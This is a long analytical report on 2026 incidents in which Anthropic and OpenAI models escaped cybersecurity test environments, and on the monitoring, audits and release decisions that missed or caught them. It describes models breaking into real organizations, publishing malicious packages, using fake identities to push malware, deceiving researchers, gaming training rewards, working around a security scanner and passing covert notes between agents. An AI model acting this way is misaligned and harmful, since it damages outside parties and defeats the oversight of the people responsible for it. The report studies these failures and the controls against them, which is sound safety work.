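On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found three incidents in six of them. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a batch that the search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million matches. It found nothing else as severe.

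In all seven runs, the model had to break into a simulated machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Irregular, an outside company, had built the exercises. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but the connection was open and neither company knew. The models ran without the filters that normally block cyberattacks, because the tests were meant to measure their full ability.

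| Model | Runs | What it did outside the exercise | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into an outside party's machine and read one person's personal information | It used up its computing budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target and copied user data | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
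| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Unreleased research model | 1 | Broke into an unrelated organization's system | It recognized a real company and stopped |

Opus 4.6 had tried eight times to abandon its exercise, but a fault in the test software kept it running. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems in the Mythos 5 incident belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them, which limited the damage. On July 27, Anthropic tried to notify the organizations from the first three incidents, and the two it could reach had not noticed anything.

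These runs were part of the tests that Anthropic regularly runs before a release, so the evidence about Mythos 5 was probably already in its files when it released the model. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally had software review only a sample of transcripts afterward. Suppose it had sampled 10% of the 141,006 runs at random. The chance of missing all six bad ones would have been

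$$0.9^6\approx0.53$$

The 10% figure is invented, but even a much larger sample can easily miss an incident that, like Mythos 5's, happened in only one run.

### Two explanations in six weeks

On July 30, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test). Its prompt had misinformed the models, so they arguably had reason to treat whatever they reached as part of the exercise. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three models it then knew were involved, had stopped by itself.

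By August 31, Anthropic believed that two alignment problems had also contributed. On September 9, it identified them as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task when this could cause harm. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written.

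Anthropic changed its mind after experimenting with the transcripts. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from its run on its own, and the copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

The researchers also replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, adding stronger signs that the systems were real. The share of replays in which the model mentioned that they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the stronger signs. The only change that made it drop the plan was a line in the transcript stating that the system was live on the public internet. If the model had simply been mistaken about its surroundings, better evidence should have made it stop more often.

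Opus 4.7 made a different error. It recognized that the company was real but assumed the attack was permitted. When researchers asked who had given permission, it answered every time that nobody had. Adding a notice that access was forbidden cut the share of replays in which it accessed the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining access was harmless browsing.

The research model's good behavior turned out to be partly luck. When Anthropic replayed its run from the point where it had stopped, the model stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. If each stretch of ten steps had the same independent chance of a stop, the model would have had a 43% chance of stopping within 100 steps. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not, the model might never have stopped.

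The July explanation was still partly right. Anthropic continues to believe the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed.

### The open connection and the undetected disposition

The open connection was an ordinary control failure. Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about internet access, and nobody checked every path to the internet before the tests began. Anthropic has since admitted that it relied mostly on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. In the spring, it had moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, but it overlooked evaluations in that effort, especially those built by outside partners.

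A process auditor can look for this kind of failure. Under the supplier controls in ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor could have asked Anthropic for proof that Irregular's environment was sealed. She would have needed the results of a connection test. A contract or a design document would not have been enough, since both companies thought the environment was sealed.

Another control failed at Anthropic over much the same period. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on the contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. The certifier's first yearly surveillance visit would have been due in about January 2026, during that period. But the public doesn't know whether the certificate covered those chats, so the failure may not count against the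 audit.

Sealing the connection would have prevented the break-ins but left Mythos 5 with the same dispositions. Anthropic's alignment audits had not detected misalignment this severe. Anthropic had seen milder forms and reported them in system cards. In a simulated business, for example, Claude Fable 5 had talked itself into fixing prices after calling the practice unethical. But Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its scope.

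After the incidents, Anthropic built such an exercise and ran it with its automated auditor. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs. The older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had lower rates still, at 21% and 22%. Anthropic warns against relying on the models' exact order.

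The 82% doesn't predict how often Mythos 5 would do harm in real use, because the auditor was trying to provoke harm and the exercise had no legitimate solution. In every harmful run, the model had also concluded, correctly, that the situation was fake in some way. Among the 141,006 runs that Anthropic first reviewed, which involved many models and many kinds of exercise, the rate of incidents was about one in 23,500. The same tendency can appear very rarely in one set of tests and in most runs of another, so a finding that a model "passed its alignment audit" means little without a description of the situations the auditors tried.

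A test by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gives better evidence about the model, because the institute deliberately connected it to the real internet. UK AISI ran one exercise 122 times with several models and found that agents took unauthorized actions against real people or organizations in ten runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten, or 21% of its 43 runs, compared with about 1% of the other models' 79 runs.

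The British test was also flawed, because its instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended solution and made the exercise very difficult or impossible to solve within the rules. Still, the other models rarely responded as Mythos 5 did. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reports that the model kept going after learning that its targets were real, and that Anthropic called this "a serious failure of alignment". Newer models began the same attack far less often in replays.

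Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to carry out a cyberattack, but its own results give some reason for doubt. In simulated coding and data tasks unrelated to hacking, Mythos 5 tried to get out of its permitted environment in 59% of runs, and the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 70%. These tasks were impossible to complete within the rules, which may be less common in practice, though users do ask for impossible things. Anthropic says the filters on its general models would have blocked the three incidents it reported in July, but it supplies Mythos 5 to selected partners without those filters.

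### What critics and defenders can each cite

Critics of process conformity can point to how Anthropic chose which version of Mythos 5 to release. It trained one version with exercises that teach a model to respect boundaries, for example by rewarding it for accepting that it could not legitimately finish a task, and another without them. The version without the exercises scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the variation Anthropic usually saw between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake and says it probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusual misalignment.

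An auditor reviewing this decision would have found that Anthropic ran the same tests on both candidates, saw a small difference in the results and had a sensible reason for its choice. Anthropic's account contains no sign that it broke a rule. This is therefore a real example of a developer following its procedures and still releasing a model in a form it later regretted.

Critics can add that no scheduled check led Anthropic to the incidents. It started looking because a competitor had disclosed a similar incident. In March, after reviewing Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had the impression that the model might have undetected misaligned behaviors. An early version of that model had already broken into an outside system in January, but Anthropic didn't find out until August. Anthropic's August risk report, which its safety framework requires, covers the period to July 15, eight days before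 the search began. The report did raise the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

Defenders can reply that the incidents resulted from bad process. A connection test would have prevented all four, and a review of every transcript would probably have revealed them months earlier. Anthropic could investigate only because it had kept the records. It stopped its cybersecurity evaluations the day it began investigating, identified the first three incidents the next day and published them within a week.

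Their best evidence concerns the disposition itself. Anthropic trains models partly on simulated tasks, some of which have flaws that let a model earn a reward by cheating. In April it froze changes to the tasks for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10% of them for problems. To see what the flaws do, researchers trained a model on 80 tasks in which models had cheated or could cheat. In a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, that model attacked in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models did. In another experiment, a version of Mythos 5 that practiced on more of the boundary exercises averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10 (lower is better), compared with 4.1 for the released model.

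So a step in the process can change what a model tends to do, and an auditor who checked how well a company reviews its training tasks might learn something about the model. At Anthropic, she might have found that human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training for too long. This is like the canners' temperature logs, because somebody has compared the process with the result. However, the comparison is far cruder, and Anthropic still has not found a root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. ISO/IEC 42001 also doesn't require this kind of review.

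The defenders' case is stronger on preventing harm than on understanding the model. If the connection had been closed, Mythos 5 would have attacked only simulated systems, as the exercise asked, and Anthropic would have had little reason to suspect its disposition. Anthropic saw that disposition because the control failed. The British institute might have discovered it anyway in July, but only because it had deliberately left its own connection open.

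Neither side can use the case to judge ISO certification, because the certificate's scope is too uncertain and nobody has searched as thoroughly for incidents at a comparable uncertified developer.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic paused cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, and several weeks' worth of higher-risk training, while it added controls. Software now monitors high-risk tests as they run, blocks a model that tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers who use unreleased models without the usual cyber filters must commit to new practices. They should confirm before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, check that the exercise can be solved, and state which systems are in scope. They should also tell the model not to access the internet, rather than tell it that it has no access.

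Most of these are ordinary controls that a process auditor could verify. They should make a repeat much less likely, but some depend on the model's cooperation. When researchers inserted a reminder of the permitted scope right before one of Mythos 5's harmful actions, the model stopped 90% of the time, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier. An auditor could confirm that every prompt states the scope without learning whether the model would still stay within it 20 hours into a task.

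Anthropic has also changed how it tests for dispositions. Its pre-release audits now include the impossible cybersecurity exercise and simulated attempts to escape a test environment, and it is adding tests that run for thousands of steps and tests with several agents. It has expanded the boundary exercises in training and says it will not accept this sort of compromise between alignment and usability again as it trains more powerful models. The new tests cover failures that have already happened, and Anthropic acknowledges that other gaps probably remain.

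Outside testing has not expanded in every respect. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the *Financial Times* reported on September 8 that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute. The institute's tests had produced some of the clearest evidence against the previous model.

The next day, Anthropic announced that METR would investigate the four incidents independently. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that Anthropic gave METR wide-ranging access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. That period would have ended in early November unless the two extended it. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December.

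Two other METR publications are easy to mistake for them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the August risk report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is about how much AI speeds up the company's research. For that assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors.

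For now, almost all public information about the four incidents comes from Anthropic, which has released the full transcript of only the Mythos 5 run. Anthropic's staff reversed their main conclusion after six weeks of closer study, so METR may revise that conclusion again.

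## What did OpenAI's checks miss, and what did they stop?

OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure that its models had broken into Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own records. OpenAI's checks had already failed publicly in April 2025, when the company released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. But in September 2026, OpenAI paused training over a minor escape and shelved a model that had done badly on alignment tests. Comparing cases from one company makes it easier to see what a procedure needs to stop a bad model.

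### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs, ChatGPT replied with lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger", according to Bloomberg, as cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI article.

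A week after the launch, OpenAI described its release checks in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Staff ran each new version on sets of questions about mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Experts spent hours chatting with it in "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and made-up facts, but mainly to track its progress. Finally, it ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and habits with those of other users.

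The scores were generally good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but none of them named sycophancy. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy either, although OpenAI's published principles for its models discourage it and its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI weighed the favorable results against the testers' vague concerns and decided to launch.

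A larger A/B test would not have helped. The test measured whether people liked the answers in the short term, and people often like flattery. More users would only have made that measurement more precise.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. In a second, more detailed account, it said that it trains its models partly by scoring their answers on a weighted mix of signals, such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. The April update made several changes, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

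As an invented example, suppose the mix deducted 0.5 points from a flattering answer, and three changes each reduced that deduction by 0.2. A flattering answer would still lose points after any one or two of the changes, but would gain 0.1 after all three. Staff could therefore test each change separately and miss the reversal. OpenAI also evaluated the combined version, but without a test for flattery.

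OpenAI noticed the problem soon after releasing the model to the public. By Sunday, April 27, user feedback and internal signals had made it clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

A process auditor would probably have found little to object to, because OpenAI had run its usual checks and no rule made a tester's impression a reason to stop the update. The company now says that it should have paid closer attention to the testers. That is easier to see in hindsight, and OpenAI does not mention how often testers had similar misgivings about updates that turned out fine. If testers find something slightly off in half of all updates, their unease is weak evidence of a problem in any one of them.

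OpenAI changed its rules anyway. It promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It also said it would block launches based on testers' judgment, even when the A/B results looked good.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills, with reduced safeguards, in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet. Agents got out and broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to pass the test. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. They also got into parts of OpenAI's own systems. An internal research model, about the size of OpenAI's best public model at the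 time, did most of this.

OpenAI published its account on August 26 in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents working on separate tasks should not have been able to communicate, but from May they left notes for one another in a shared internal service. People or software at OpenAI detected signs of trouble several times before the company understood what was happening.

| Date | Sign of trouble | What OpenAI did |
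|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Training and testing continued |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to the message board | On-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation |
| July 4 and 5 | Heavy agent activity caused the shared service to fail | The security team opened an incident, had the service rebuilt by July 8, and the hacking tests resumed |
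| July 19 | A security alert flagged unusual use of credentials | Staff began stopping the tests and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board, according to OpenAI, although two other groups at the company had seen it. On June 27, the on-call staff had a warning but decided it did not justify stopping. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. This suggests the earlier rules left too much to whoever was on duty. As with the GPT-4o testers, it is hard to know how alarming the June warning looked at the time.

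A reader of OpenAI's published policies would not have seen any of this. On May 28, two days after an agent first reached the internet without permission, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which it based partly on ISO 42001. While the agents were using the message board, an auditor could have checked the framework against the California and EU laws it addresses.

The monitoring most likely to catch the agents was not running. OpenAI used software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct on many training runs and most internal coding work. It did not extend the software to these hacking tests, as Constantin's report of an underestimated model suggested. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but it applies to the system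 OpenAI runs now, after studying this incident closely, and not to the one it could have switched on in July.

OpenAI also found that its training may have reinforced the behavior. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code and probed the limits of their tools. They were sometimes rewarded for this. One agent, asked to recreate a piece of software, obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward. Unauthorized messages between agents also became more common during training. OpenAI says only that the rewarded cheating "may have contributed" to the break-in, and the increase in such behavior during training cannot prove that it did. Anthropic's experiment, in which a model trained on flawed tasks attacked a simulated Hugging Face, makes the explanation more credible.

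The test encouraged persistence. It included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Some agents refused to join in after reading about the attacks. Another hesitated, then went ahead after a different agent told it to, as though that agent could give permission. Testers who examine one agent at a time could miss that weakness.

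The model's setup mattered at least as much as the model itself. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to break into infrastructure during the same kind of test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. This supports companies that rely on layers of safeguards, but it also means that a reassuring product test may provide very little evidence of how the same model would behave in a research cluster.

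The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page outside analysis on the same day as OpenAI's own report. However, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between July 7 and July 13. That week included the break-in but not the warnings in May and June or the decision to keep the evaluation running, so the public knows about those mainly from OpenAI.

### The September pause

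OpenAI responded by monitoring far more of its research. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) says that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. Software now had to check all training and evaluation in which models of roughly GPT-5.6 Sol's ability or higher used tools. These checks used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models did. If the software raised its most serious kind of alert, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

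On September 20, soon after the new arrangements began, an agent in training that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article on OpenAI's later account. In the spring and summer, OpenAI had taken weeks to understand what its agents were doing.

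Stopping the run took another two and a half hours. If this alert was of the most serious kind, OpenAI missed its own target by about two hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. OpenAI has since built a central system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no way to stop it. An auditor could check this part of the process directly by giving the order and timing the response.

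OpenAI's safety case for the training had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. OpenAI said publicly that it therefore stopped the affected run and later decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

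The Nimrod team's safety case also contained plain signs that the argument was incomplete, but nobody acted on them. OpenAI had written down the assumptions behind its argument, so a minor incident could contradict one of them. When that happened, the company stopped other work that might depend on the same assumption while it found the cause and added two independent layers of network blocking.

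The safety case may not have been the only reason for the pause. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that it was reviewing other incidents in which its agents exceeded their instructions on federal government websites. Lawmakers were already pressing AI companies to slow down. OpenAI dates the pause from September 20 to October 1, but it disclosed those other incidents on September 25, so work on some models may have continued for several days after the escape.

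### The release that OpenAI shelved

During the pause, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). The model was meant to handle more complex tasks with less human help than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Safety chief Saachi Jain told the *Wall Street Journal* that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of the company's standards.

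GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. One measured whether the model stayed within its authorized scope, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* that the model also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

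In April 2025, OpenAI's tests gave favorable scores but did not measure the behavior that was going wrong, though a few testers felt uneasy. In September 2026, its tests did measure the problem behavior, and people with the authority to cancel the launch acted on the results. Both the tests and the response were necessary. In June 2026, the on-call staff could have stopped the evaluation, but they did not recognize what the warning meant. Even a long, well-documented procedure cannot stop a problem if none of its tests covers the problem or if a bad result does not reach someone able and willing to act on that result.

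A relevant test can fail to stop a release if the result is unclear. Anthropic's tests showed slightly worse alignment in the version of Mythos 5 it chose to release, but the company judged the gap to be normal variation. OpenAI has not published how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short or what its threshold is. If the standard is only that a new model must be no worse than the last one, a model as deceptive as its predecessor would pass.

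The decision was also easier than some because OpenAI had released a strong new model, GPT-6 Astra, earlier that month, and two months of bad publicity had given it more reason to avoid a risky launch. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026), so the cancellation only delayed an improved model by weeks. Still, canceling a launch weeks before its planned date is costly, and nobody outside the company appears to have forced OpenAI to do it.

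The tests also covered problems that OpenAI had just encountered. Exceeding authorized scope had been central to the Hugging Face break-in, and the company had promised in 2025 to treat deception as a possible reason to block a launch. Like the tests Anthropic added after its incidents, OpenAI's tests provide less assurance about misbehavior that nobody at the company has seen yet.

### Reviews before training and internal use

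A company can decide to halt a model at points other than its release. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had paused internal use of a long-running model after several incidents, including one in which the model worked around a security scanner. Each step could look acceptable on its own, but staff would not have approved the result. OpenAI's earlier tests had missed this behavior, and staff discovered it only by monitoring the model at work, according to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, identify this model as one of those that attacked Hugging Face. Pausing staff use would not by itself have stopped the hacking tests in which that attack began.

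In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI requires a safety review of a model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to internal use, and again before a public release. During research it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. A model in internal use can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so it must first pass tests of its alignment and of how easily staff can monitor it. Some of these tests replay records of real coding work. Before a public release, OpenAI adds more evaluations and, for its most capable models, tests by outsiders.

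OpenAI says it will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. It is working toward full safety cases for training, but says they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aircraft or nuclear plants because new abilities emerge at each level of capability. The September incident supports both the use of safety cases and OpenAI's caution about them, since the safety case was useful because one of its assumptions was wrong.

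How well these reviews work depends on the people who can act on them. Coggins and colleagues found that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company's leaders reject the safety group's advice. The outcome in September was cautious, but an outsider can't tell from the framework how the leaders would decide under more competitive pressure.

On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many staff at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies reportedly have models far more powerful than their public ones, and those models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. The report is not based on a survey, and worried employees may be more likely than satisfied ones to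 talk to reporters. But they have seen models that outsiders have not, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o is a reason not to dismiss impressions that no test has confirmed.

OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Chief executive Sam Altman had already said in August that its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic argued at the time that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. In November it told Axios that it might slow down or hold back, and six days after the report it announced a six-week delay to its latest model.

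Staff at both companies are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic says that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and the Hugging Face case supports this, because OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage. A company that kept its strongest models internal would lose the checks that come with a release, including system cards, outside tests and public complaints. The safety of those models would then depend on the reviews before training and internal use, which outsiders can see least.

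## Would testing the model directly settle the question?

Outsiders who run a model themselves can measure some of what a certificate leaves out. On December 1, 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes the results of 17 safety benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, which means satisfying the checks on a task while defeating its purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an example in which Gray Swan asked an agent to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

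Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios across 11 environments, repeating each variant five times. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. The table shows some scores from the tracker and from Faisal's article.

| Developer | Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
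| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate predates both of these Claude models. Knowing about the certificate would not have helped a customer choose between them, although Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often. The gap between Google's models is much wider but harder to connect to a certificate. Bologa lists Google Cloud among the certified companies, but Google DeepMind develops the Gemini models, so the certificate may not cover how Google trains them.

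Some of these differences may come from better processes. For example, Anthropic repaired many of its training tasks in 2026, which could explain part of the improvement from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. But only a test of the models could show a customer that anything had changed.

The scores are rough. Gray Swan's confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank means little. A model that always cheats in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others has the same 4% average as one that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario, but the first would be a bad choice for a company whose work resembles that one scenario. Rankings also depend on the property being tested. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it sells private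 evaluations to AI developers, which gives it some reason not to offend them.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated least, is also a very capable hacker. The British institute UK AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with the country's National Cyber Security Centre, without deliberately planting a way in. According to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models broke in on every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11.

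UK AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. The result therefore doesn't show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company. But an auditor could learn from it that a great deal depends on OpenAI's safeguards, and could not have learned this from a record showing only that the company had tested for cyber risk.

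### How many runs it takes to see a rare failure

One successful break-in proves that a model can break in, but a hundred well-behaved runs don't prove that it always behaves well. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability $p$ on each run, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no misbehavior in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean record still leaves reasonably open:

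$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a model completes 1,000 test runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3%. At that rate, customers who used it for a million similar tasks would see about 3,000 failures.

The same formula gives the number of runs a tester needs to catch a rare behavior. At the rate of the Claude incidents, six in 141,006 runs, a tester would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one attack on a real organization. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy cost about $50 in computing, and at that price 70,000 runs would cost $3.5 million. Six events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. It could plausibly be anywhere from one in 11,000 runs to one in 64,000, and at the lower rate the tester would need about 190,000 runs.

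These figures hold only if the tester recognizes misbehavior when it happens. A tester who catches only half the cases needs twice as many runs. UK AISI uses a language model to look for cheating in its test records, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases. The US standards agency, NIST, warns that its cheating figures show what its analysis tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) tries to avoid the problem by building opportunities to cheat into the tasks, so that software can reliably detect when an agent takes one. An agent might still find a way to cheat that the designers didn't plant.

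Safeguards have a similar problem, because attackers can try again. In Gray Swan's test, 1.4% of attempts to get help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Developers can reduce this risk by banning users who keep trying, but the test score doesn't measure how well they do that.

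Testers don't have to wait for rare behavior to occur by chance, because they can set up situations that provoke it. Anthropic's rebuilt cybersecurity exercise led Mythos 5 to do something severely harmful in about 80% of runs, so a handful of runs would have been enough to expose the problem. The difficulty is in converting that figure into a rate of harm in real use, which depends on how often each situation arises:

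$$P(\text{harm})=\sum_{s}P(s)\times P(\text{harm}\mid s)$$

Here $s$ stands for a type of situation. If something like the exercise comes up in one task out of 100,000, an 80% rate means eight harmful episodes per million tasks. If it comes up once in 1,000 tasks, there would be 800. A test measures how often the model causes harm in a situation, but nobody has good data on how often the situation comes up, particularly for a model that hasn't been released yet. Anthropic says it is "an open research problem" to build alignment tests that give a representative picture of how a model will behave once deployed.

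### Getting a model to do its best

A model may fail to show a dangerous capability in testing because the testers did a poor job. Capability elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, for example by giving it better tools, more attempts or a larger budget. It includes turning off the model's safeguards, since a model that refuses to attack a network may still be able to do it.

A test's result depends heavily on how many tokens (fragments of text) and attempts the model is allowed. UK AISI plots progress through an earlier 32-step simulated attack against the number of tokens a model uses. Mythos Preview, the first model to finish the attack, did so in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. A tester who ran only two attempts would have had about an even chance of seeing no success, and might have reported that the model couldn't do it.

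The choice of exercises matters too. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports on challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top category, "Elite". This doesn't contradict the Zero Energy result, since the two tests cover different skills. But a reader who saw only Irregular's Elite score would get a very different impression of the model from one who saw only UK AISI's. The labels are also a poor guide to how hard a challenge is for a model. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges (17%) than on the easy ones (14%).

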